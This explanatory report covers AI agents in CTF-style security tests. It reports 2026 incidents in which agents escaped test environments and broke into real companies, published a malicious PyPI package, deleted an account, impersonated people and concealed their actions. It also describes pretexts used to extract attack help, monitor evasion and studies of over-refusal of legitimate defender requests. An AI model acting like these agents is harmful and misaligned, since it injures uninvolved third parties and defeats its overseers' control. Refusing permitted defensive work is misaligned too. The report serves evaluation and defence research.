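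The training result is more relevant to publishing benchmarks. The agent was trained on its 33 successful runs from the 54 practice tasks, and it then did better on the 36 tasks it had not practised. Collecting the runs, training the model and testing it took 7.1 hours of computing. Training for twice as long made the agent's attempts more alike, so repeated attempts helped less. An attacker therefore doesn't need CTF-Dojo's records to make some progress. A few dozen successful runs by the attacker's own model may be enough if there are similar puzzles to practise on, which InterCode-CTF provided here.

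Wei and colleagues want evaluators to assume that attackers will make these changes. At a minimum, evaluators should keep increasing the number of attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. Wei and colleagues released their own code because they think flawed assessments give a false sense of security and the benefits of better ones outweigh the potential misuse.

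### Publish, withhold or wait?

Fang and colleagues, who had tested agents on websites, reached the opposite conclusion about their own work. Happe and Cito quote them as saying that security researchers commonly describe an attack in general terms but withhold the code and detailed instructions so that defenders can prepare. They thought the drawbacks of a public release outweighed the benefits, and offered their materials only on request.

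Happe and Cito reply that researchers should treat a flaw differently from a tool. A flaw in one company's product gives attackers a way in until the company fixes it, so the finder should normally tell the company before anyone else. A general tool such as sqlmap, which tests websites for one kind of database attack, doesn't expose any particular company, and security professionals routinely publish such tools. Happe and Cito put AI agents and their prompts in the same class as sqlmap.

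They admit that autonomy increases the damage an agent could do, but they would rather have a person approve dangerous steps than keep the software secret. This is sensible protection against accidents, but it doesn't stop a criminal, who can download the agent and remove the approval step.

Their survey of security tools includes a precedent for more caution. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that lets professional testers imitate intruders by controlling computers after a break-in. Companies that sell such software often check a buyer's background first, although free alternatives exist.

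Zhang and colleagues published Cybench in full and defended the decision on grounds of reproducibility. They conceded that a result can be wrong even when its code and data are public, but argued that keeping them secret can make the result impossible to reproduce. Later work has strengthened their case. Because Milner and colleagues could run the challenges and inspect what happened, they discovered how often agents simply found an exposed flag. If the benchmarks had stayed private, their builders might still be reporting those flags as evidence of skill.

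Withholding ordinary CTF tasks would also achieve little, because a benchmark saves an attacker some work but rarely provides anything new. Most of the puzzles were public before anyone made a benchmark from them, and CTF-Dojo showed that a language model can package hundreds of them within minutes.

Solution records deserve more caution, especially those from the strongest models. A record shows the order of the commands, how the agent recovered from mistakes and when it abandoned a bad idea, all of which a weaker model can imitate. CTF-Dojo's records came from open-weight models that anyone could run, so they revealed little that others could not have produced. Records of a leading closed model writing exploits for real software could teach much more. Auditors need such records, but a developer can share them privately without publishing them.

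A private test set avoids some of these problems. Attackers cannot train on it, and models are less likely to have memorised the answers. However, outsiders have to trust whoever runs the test. Builders can reduce the need for this trust by publishing their method and a few sample tasks, and letting an independent examiner inspect the rest.

Delayed release is another compromise. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix and then waits another 30 days before publishing the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days. The Zero Day Initiative, which also reports flaws to vendors, allows 120 days.

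These deadlines work because a repair closes the flaw, but there is no similar repair for a benchmark or an agent. Delaying the release of solution records would still help, because the records become less useful to attackers as freely available models improve. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, open-weight models would gain little from records released after half a year, and researchers could still study them.

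### The CTF label as an excuse

Calling a task a CTF suggests that the target is a practice system. Attackers have used this label as a pretext when asking AI models for help with real attacks.

A model cannot tell whether a request is legitimate by reading it more carefully, because a student, a hired tester and a thief could all send the same words and add that the system's owner had agreed. An agent with access to the network can look for further clues, but they are seldom conclusive. For example, a private network address is as normal inside a company as in a CTF.

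*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that models should give less weight to a request's stated purpose. The researchers gave three leading models two requests for identical actions, with different introductions. The models refused one and complied with the other, although the potential harm was the same.

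Linder and colleagues, most of them at the testing company Irregular, would judge a request by its technical substance. They ask how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise it would take without the model. They weigh these factors against how much the answer would help a defender and how often legitimate users ask for such things. A developer can then decide how much risk to accept.

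By this standard, a model could explain the Night Bakery's flaw to anyone, since beginners' textbooks cover it and the explanation adds little to an attacker's abilities. It might refuse to write a complete exploit for a power station's control software, even if the user called it a CTF puzzle. The approach treats honest and dishonest users alike, so some students with hard puzzles would get no help. It also judges one request at a time. Linder and colleagues warn that requests that look harmless separately can add up to a serious attack, so they want developers to monitor the whole sequence as well.

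### Refusals in a student contest

Safeguards that rely on how a request sounds also obstruct people doing nothing wrong. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect a live network against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, but the three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them.

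Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The students had the most trouble with some of the work that defenders most need to do:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. But a statistical model based only on whether a prompt contained attack terms or a claim of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance, while one based on the meaning of the whole prompt did much better. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models were reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests. Defenders can hardly avoid this resemblance, because they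 have to understand an attack to stop it.

The models refused more often when students mentioned their role in the contest or their permission, rejecting 21.8% of those prompts and 11.6% of the rest. Students may have been more likely to explain themselves when asking for something sensitive, but that doesn't seem to account for the whole difference, because the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the explanations from those prompts and kept the tasks the same. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them. At New York University's contest in 2023, by contrast, such claims had gotten ChatGPT to help.

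The study has limits. Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, and they counted vague answers as refusals too. They had no malicious prompts for comparison, so they could not measure how many attacks the same caution would have prevented. Claude Fable 5 refused few requests in a defensive exercise, which suggests that newer models may do better, though the tasks were different. Even a low refusal rate can matter when an agent defends a network alone, because the agent may stop halfway and leave the system exposed, whereas a student can rephrase a question or ask a teammate.

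### Checking the person

AI developers cannot tell from a request alone who sent it, so they have begun to check users' identities separately. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automatic identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a small number of organisations. It later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence. Users in the highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained for security work.

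Companies can request access for a whole team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI still prohibits verified users from stealing data, creating or spreading malicious software, or testing systems without permission. It also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

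Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one access tier until October 2026, when the company split it into three. Anthropic loosens the safeguards on its existing models according to the user's tier, whereas OpenAI gave its most trusted users a specially trained model.

| Anthropic's tier | Main work allowed | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, handling incidents, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
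| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual needs a paid account and government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must provide its registration number and confirm that it follows certain security practices. For Red Team Access, these include background checks on staff. A company's own testing team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

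No tier permits extortion, physical damage or attacks that knock a service offline. By default, Anthropic keeps records of what members do so that it can investigate misuse, though some organisations are exempt. It also warns that approved users may still be refused help with work their tier allows.

These checks restore the accountability that is lost when a stranger types a request into a chatbot. A developer that knows its users can trace misuse, as Calgary could in its virus laboratory, and a person who has shown a passport has more to lose than one with an anonymous account. But knowing who someone is does not establish that they have permission to attack a particular system. Even in Red Team Access, Anthropic relies largely on the organisation's word that each test is authorised.

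The checks also give AI companies considerable power to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that a government could force the applicant to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns about misuse are understandable, but they could exclude a capable security team because of where it is based.

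The programmes suit students poorly. Anthropic's descriptions of its tiers mention neither students nor CTFs. A student with a paid account could seek Defense Access as an individual researcher, but that tier does not cover writing exploits, which many CTF puzzles require. A university can apply as an organisation, but Red Team Access requires evidence suited to professional testers, and 75 places would not have been enough for the 120 students in Singapore's introductory course. Students and criminals blocked by the safeguards can both turn to an open-weight model that refuses less often and requires no identification.

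## What happened when AI agents in CTF-style tests reached real systems?

In the summer of 2026, several developers admitted that their own AI agents had broken into other people's systems during tests. Most of the agents were attempting CTF-style challenges against fictional companies.

In July, during a test, OpenAI models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) identifies the test as ExploitGym. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records.

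### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes the company's review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model entered real systems without permission. Anthropic grouped the six runs into three incidents, each involving a different model and a different organisation.

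In every case, the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. The environment did have internet access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, the testing company that built it. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models ran without the filters that normally block misuse, though they had received their usual safety training.

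Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. In four runs, it failed to get the flag from its intended target, then found and attacked a real company with almost the same name as the test's fictional company. It obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to a fuller assessment that Anthropic published on 9 September, it also deleted a user's account in one run.

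Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where most Python programmers get their software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the model used login details from that system to enter the company's database. Anthropic's count of three affected organisations includes this company but not the owners of the other 14 systems.

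The third model was an unreleased model that Anthropic uses for research. Its target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours, so the model searched for the flag elsewhere. It scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting its review. The earliest dated from April, but nobody had looked closely enough at the records before the review. By 30 July Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

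In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which the review had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, many of them from training or from tests unrelated to security, and found nothing else as serious.

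### How the models responded to signs that the targets were real

In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company's system was real. It continued each time, and in two runs it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 noticed early that PyPI looked real. It wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be an attack and unacceptable, but quickly concluded that it was in a simulation. When security scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were scripted actors.

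The research model spent much longer on the question. It ran tests and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). The models had been told something false, and it was arguably reasonable for them to believe it.

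The September assessment withdrew much of this. Anthropic's researchers had restarted the models from chosen points in the original records, changed what the models could see, and counted how often they continued.

Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69% of the unaltered replays. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business barely changed this (67%). A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore acted less often when told it lacked permission, but it almost never raised the question of permission unprompted. It treated a site it could reach from the exercise network as a permitted target.

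The researchers also gave Mythos 5 stronger evidence that PyPI was real at the point where it committed to its plan. The model then acknowledged that the registry might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

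Mythos 5 could recognise real systems. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, however, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly identified the systems as real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

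The research model's decision to stop was also partly luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945^10). Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

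The research model behaved very differently once the researchers added an instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty. It then gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. In January, the early Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon its task after accidentally making its own target unreachable, but a bug in Anthropic's software kept the command from working.

Replays are imperfect evidence because the restarted model starts with a record of its own earlier attacks, another model often has to simulate the responses of outside systems, and language models grade much of the result. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, but the findings contradict the more flattering account it gave in July, which is some reason to trust them.

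### One invented name and four AI developers

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm's engineers made up a company name for a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized business. They usually check that such names are not in use, but this time they missed a little-known domain. The models stayed inside the simulation in most runs, but in a handful, often after hundreds of turns, a model tried to get into the real site.

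Irregular points out that the instructions gave the model its target's internal addresses and never directed it to the real domain. Anthropic points out that no prompt said which systems were in scope. Both statements can be true, since instructions can name a target without saying that other systems are off limits.

Three other developers had the same problem with Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. The next day Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had attacked a third party, according to US senator Blunt Rochester's (2026) letter to the company. Google confirmed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, as Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports.

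| Developer | What it disclosed about Irregular's tests | Part played by the matching name |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents in seven runs | Explains one incident, in four runs |
| OpenAI | A break-in at one website | Explains it |
| Meta | A break-in at one third-party service | Not mentioned in its statement |
| Google | Break-ins at three companies | Explains one; the others followed web searches for the name |

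Irregular argues that the later disclosures are not materially separate incidents. It says that they all concern the issue Anthropic made public on 30 July and that this issue came from a single scenario. According to The News, a spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue".

This account is broadly right about the cause, since all the cases in the table came from internet access that should not have been available in one company's test environment. But the single scenario does not cover every case. Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and that the January case came from another challenge in the same environment. The matching name had nothing to do with the PyPI package or the research model's break-in. Irregular also mentions only one instance of a model finding published login details for another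 site, while Google reports two.

The developers' figures add up to nine victims: four for Anthropic, three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. But if the name led all four developers' models to the same company, the true number is about six. Outsiders can't check, because none of the developers has named the company. Opus 4.7 did find accounts in the company's system that seemed to belong to earlier CTF attempts. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents left them, but they may have come from Anthropic's own runs.

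Irregular works for all four developers and has a commercial interest in presenting the break-ins as one old fault that it has already fixed. Treating them as one fault makes sense as a count of the testers' mistakes, but it makes less sense for the companies whose systems the agents entered, because each break-in did separate damage.

Google's account is the hardest to assess. It told the Wall Street Journal that Gemini had stopped in all three cases after realising that it had entered a real service. Google therefore did not regard the incidents as misalignment, and it saw no need to disclose them because it believed they had done no harm. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a list of such incidents, notes that Google had known about them since July. Stopping was better than continuing, but Gemini stopped only after it had got in. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but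 replays showed that this was unusual. Google has not said which model it was testing, and the published accounts mention no similar replays.

### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI's case was different because it had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. Its *Incident Report* says the agents needed to download tools, and that AISI wanted them to have what a capable human attacker would have. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

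AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project that it had apparently mistaken for part of the task. It invented people to vouch for the code and messaged the project's real maintainers. When someone objected publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code.

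AISI found no resulting harm, but it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. Willison reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report showing that a suspicious member of the public tested the code in an isolated environment, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment.

One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol, which took two of the 19 actions, reused a login token that another developer's agent had left exposed.

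Anthropic's September assessment found that Claude had never tried to conceal its actions or coordinate with other agents, but it covered only the four incidents in Irregular's environment. The finding does not extend to AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 tried to do both.

The agents in AISI's test had clearer limits than those in Irregular's. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. It did not explain what they could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable without going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks the mistake encouraged the behaviour but does not fully explain it, because some agents acted the same way even when they had all the instructions they needed.

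AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which an agent accepted that GitHub, which hosts the project, was real but thought the developers there were part of the exercise.

The evaluation was meant to measure attack skill. Its controls did not protect outsiders, and general security monitoring raised the alarm because nobody was watching the agents as they worked. The report is therefore generous to AISI in presenting the episode as the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover in a controlled evaluation.

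### Why the two rates cannot be compared

The rates of misbehavior at AISI and Anthropic can't be meaningfully compared. Agents misbehaved in ten of 122 runs at AISI (8.2%) and six of 141,006 at Anthropic (about 0.004%), which makes the AISI rate almost 2,000 times as high.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained access to somebody's system, while AISI counted runs in which an agent did anything unsanctioned, including opening accounts with outside services. The attacks AISI describes mostly failed, so few if any of its ten runs would meet Anthropic's definition.

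The totals also cover different kinds of runs. Anthropic's 141,006 were all the runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, whatever the exercise. Many of those models presumably had a working target and no reason to leave it. All of AISI's runs used one of two difficult ranges, with an open connection. Nobody has published how many of Anthropic's runs tested the model's restraint by combining an open connection with a target the model could not reach or beat. If only 600 did, six bad runs would be 1% of them.

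Nine of AISI's ten bad runs came from Mythos 5, out of its 43 attempts (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 (3%), and the other five models had none in 44. The 21% is not a reliable rate for Mythos 5 because some agents built on what earlier ones had left online, including instructions, so the runs were not all independent.

The searches differed too. AISI could combine automated scanning with expert reading of a small set of runs. Anthropic relied on an AI search of its much larger set, which missed the records containing the January incident. Irregular gives another rate, fewer than one in 10,000 "advanced simulations", based on its own definition and total.

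A fair comparison would give different models the same task with the same access. Anthropic attempted this in simulation, using CTF tasks that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

These percentages are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary test, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever the models did serious harm, their reasoning also included the correct conclusion that something about the situation was fake. The difference between models is more informative, since they all faced the same kind of provocation. The older Opus 4.7 did severe harm in 22% of runs, far fewer than Mythos 5, which suggests that newer models don't always behave better.

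### An operator's error, a fault in the model, or both?

Irregular emphasises the test's set-up and sees nothing notable in any particular model's behaviour, because the real company's security was so weak that most leading models could have broken in. Willison takes a similar view of AISI's test, finding it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no misuse filters attacked real targets.

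The conditions that protect outsiders in a classroom CTF had failed before any agent made a decision. Irregular's environment gave the models internet access even though their prompts had ruled it out. Nobody had told them what was out of scope, and nobody was watching them closely. Two of Anthropic's four models had lost the target they were supposed to attack, and one of those could not quit. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

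Isolation would have prevented the attacks whether the models' judgement was good or bad, so its effectiveness doesn't show that their judgement was sound. The variation between runs is better evidence of how the models' judgement mattered. Many agents had access to Irregular's faulty environment, and the vast majority kept to their assigned targets. At AISI, seven models had the same kind of access, and one of them took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. The open connection made the attacks possible, but it cannot by itself explain why only some agents used it to attack.

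Anthropic now says the incidents reveal biased reasoning and recklessness in its models. By recklessness it means a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Part of this recklessness looks like a tendency to continue a course of action already begun. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.

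The model's faults may stem from a decision by its developer, Anthropic. The company had prepared some training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found that version much more usable, but Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. A version trained with more such exercises showed less biased reasoning. Anthropic found no single root cause, so the omission is at most part of the explanation.

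Switching off the misuse filters was less clearly a mistake. Anthropic's filters would have blocked all three of its main incidents, but they react to the opening instructions, which describe an attack exercise, so they would have ended the test before it measured anything.

Anthropic also tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning along with its actions. It would probably have missed the PyPI incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated and flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about half when the researchers removed the reasoning, so Mythos 5's bad judgement had made this safeguard less effective.

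The January incident was mainly the operator's fault, since the model had repeatedly tried to stop, though it never questioned whether it had permission to enter the systems it found. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the operator and the model share the blame more evenly. The missing scope rule helps explain why the model turned to the real company, but not why it deleted an account after describing the users as real people.

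In the PyPI case, the model's judgement deserves more of the blame, because Mythos 5 had worked out for itself why publishing the package could be wrong and then argued the objection away. At AISI, the operator chose to open the connection without setting clear rules for its use, but nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. These facts don't settle who is legally responsible, and a model's mistaken belief that a company was fictional did not mean the company had consented.

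### Later incidents and outside reviews

Some other incidents in 2026 did not involve CTF-style tests. For example, Willison's list includes OpenAI agents that exchanged thousands of messages through public wikis while doing web research. An incident in October was much more like those of the summer, although it was unrelated to Irregular's faulty environment. According to the AI Incident Database, Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, had given agents an impossible benchmark task. The agents probed Epoch AI's live website and posed as employees to ask for information about the benchmark. In a later, unapproved test, agents got round a block and reached the site again. Epoch AI reported that the agents had not accessed anything private.

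Most of the evidence about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wants outsiders to investigate the most serious cases and find out why the agents acted as they did. In August, METR and Redwood Research published a review of the Hugging Face incident. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to records and staff. AISI was also discussing a review with METR.

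METR also checked its own tests. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. An initial scan can miss incidents, however, as Anthropic's first scan missed the one in January.

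## What would make a CTF test of an AI agent acceptable now?

Developers still need to know what their next models can do, so evaluators have kept testing while the reviews continue. AISI paused its highest-risk security tests after its agents targeted real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute has tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. It could then resume most of the work.

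### What evaluators have changed

Official guidance offered little help in the summer. *Best Practice*, the guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, had contributions from ten governments and institutions, but it leaves tests of agents, including how their sandboxes are configured, to other documents.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA filled much of the gap on 16 October with ten voluntary practices, published in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments for AI models. The Australian government followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests with reduced safeguards.

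| Change | Who has adopted, promised or recommended it |
|---|---|
| A written scope | US agencies recommend it; OpenAI promised to review how it agrees scope with outside testers |
| Internet access only for a stated reason | AISI has adopted it; US agencies recommend a strict list of permitted addresses |
| Monitoring during the run | AISI has adopted it; US agencies recommend it; Irregular is expanding human review |
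| Checks that tasks are solvable | AISI is adding them |
| Checks that invented names are unused | Irregular recommends them before each run |
| Rules and controls for stopping | US and Australian agencies recommend them; OpenAI promised to review its own |
| Prompt notice to victims | US agencies recommend it; OpenAI promised a clearer process |

A written scope helps, and it takes only a paragraph. In Anthropic's replays, reminding Mythos 5 of the scope usually stopped it for a while, whereas evidence that its target was real made little difference. Likewise, when AISI edited Mythos 5's summary of its work to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, the model attacked as often as before, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. An evaluator should therefore state the scope outright and not expect the agent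 to infer it.

An AI agent can break even a clear rule about what it may attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes an AISI test on a simulated internet, where the model could attack its target through other people's software. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then rewrote the instructions so that only listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked the simulated third parties.

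Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. An evaluator who lets an agent ask for permission needs either a person to answer or an automated reply of "no".

Monitoring is difficult because ordinary security software looks for attacks, and the agent is supposed to be attacking. Irregular compares the task to finding a needle in a "highly suspicious haystack". Monitoring becomes much easier if it checks where the traffic goes. When a test gives the agent no reason to leave the range, any connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the agent intended. This check becomes less useful as the evaluator gives the agent access to more of the internet.

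The US agencies also want evaluators to monitor the model's reasoning, its scaffold and the machine it runs on, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Evaluators should keep the logs out of the agent's reach and plant decoys that raise an alarm if it strays.

An agent that cannot solve its task by the intended route has more reason to look for another. Testers can catch broken tasks with solution scripts like those Zhang and colleagues wrote for Cybench, provided they run the scripts in the finished environment. A target can still fail after this check, so the agent also needs a way to give up.

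Irregular wants to check invented names before each run because people register new web domains all the time. A simpler solution for web addresses is to use the endings .test and .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. An invented bakery's address ending in .test cannot belong to a real bakery. An agent that searches for the bakery's name could still find a real business, so a test with web access needs the name check as well.

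If an agent strays, the US agencies recommend ending its run automatically and pausing similar agents. Before restarting, evaluators should check that the repaired controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if those systems were not its final target. In the PyPI case, that would include the owners of the 14 other systems that ran Mythos 5's package.

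Victims can be notified promptly only if incidents are discovered promptly. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police and that went undetected for 72 days. The co-founder complains that the US guidance addresses AI developers and leaves potential victims to protect themselves. This is a fair description of the intended audience, though the agencies do ask evaluators to notify victims and give outsiders a way to report incidents.

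All of this remains voluntary. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not want to mandate requirements but hopes that shared practices can later inform formal standards. NIST plans further guidance and a working group on containing agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Irregular promised a white paper on best practice in August but does not appear to have published it by early December.

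### How much internet access does a test need?

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet. If a test without internet access makes a model look weaker than it is, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards and put the public at risk. AISI had similar reasons for its open connection. It now says that staff must actively justify internet access, and admits that it did not revisit the risk quickly enough as models improved.

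Irregular and AISI disagree less than it seems, since Irregular asks only for controlled access and AISI still wants realistic tests. Neither specifies how much access a particular test needs.

| Set-up | What it can measure | What it may miss or distort | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed range | Finding flaws, exploiting them and moving between machines | Online research and use of new tools | Nobody outside, unless the agent breaks out |
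| Simulated internet services | The same, plus whether the agent attacks bystanders | Conduct, if the agent suspects a simulation | Nobody outside, unless the agent breaks out |
| Short list of permitted sites | Use of live tools and documentation | Skill, if the agent finds the answers | People who run or use those sites |
| Open internet | The widest range of real attack methods | Skill, if the agent finds the answers | Anyone the agent can reach |

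A sealed range can still be difficult, and evaluators could add much of what ranges lack without connecting them to the internet. Help Net Security points out that Zero Energy, for example, had none of the neglected old software common on real networks.

Evaluators have to make sure that a sealed range is cut off from outside networks. In the July escape that ended at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, an intermediary program that supplied software packages to the test environment, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Evaluators can remove that route by copying the packages in beforehand and disconnecting the proxy.

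Simulated services let an evaluator test how an agent treats bystanders without putting real ones at risk. The main drawback is that a model may behave differently if it notices the simulation. Help Net Security reports that this was AISI's main reservation about the Astra results. The problem matters more for a test of restraint than for a test of skill, because a model that exploits a simulated server has shown that it can do so, even if it noticed the simulation.

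Evaluators who limit an agent to a short list of permitted sites can easily choose the wrong ones. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* describes a test in which the firm Frontier Security let a Kimi model reach the sites it needed for software packages. The list allowed access to GitHub, so the model downloaded the benchmark's files and read the answer key. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that agents tested by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, solved some Cybench challenges by finding flags or walkthroughs online. Internet access made these tests less realistic, because a company under attack has no published walkthrough.

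Limiting an agent to a list of permitted sites can still put the people who use those sites at risk. Mythos 5 deceived software maintainers on GitHub and published a malicious package on PyPI, and both sites would be obvious choices for such a list. A read-only copy of the needed files avoids both problems, because the agent can install a package from the copy but cannot publish one or write to its author.

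Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* summarises a proposal by Ava Callegari to test AI agents in stages. Evaluators would start with simulated networks, then move to monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. They would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval. This order is good if evaluators have to show at each stage what the previous one could not measure.

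Few CTF tests would need to go beyond the first stage, since the containers can usually hold everything needed to solve a puzzle. The case for live access is strongest for tests of how agents research companies and deceive people. Even in those tests, evaluators can create their own accounts and recruit volunteers to play the targets. This may make the tests less realistic, but it avoids involving people who run open-source projects and have not agreed to take part.

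### Who answers when an agent attacks an outsider?

An agent that enters a stranger's computer has no authorisation, regardless of its prompt. It is harder to establish whether anyone has committed a crime, because a court cannot try a model and prosecutors would have to prove what a person intended or knew.

A tester who honestly believed the range was sealed would probably not have committed the basic offence in either the US, where it requires intent, or Britain, where it requires knowledge. Offences of reckless damage do not cover such a tester either, because the US one also requires intentional unauthorised access and the British one requires an act that the person knows to be unauthorised.

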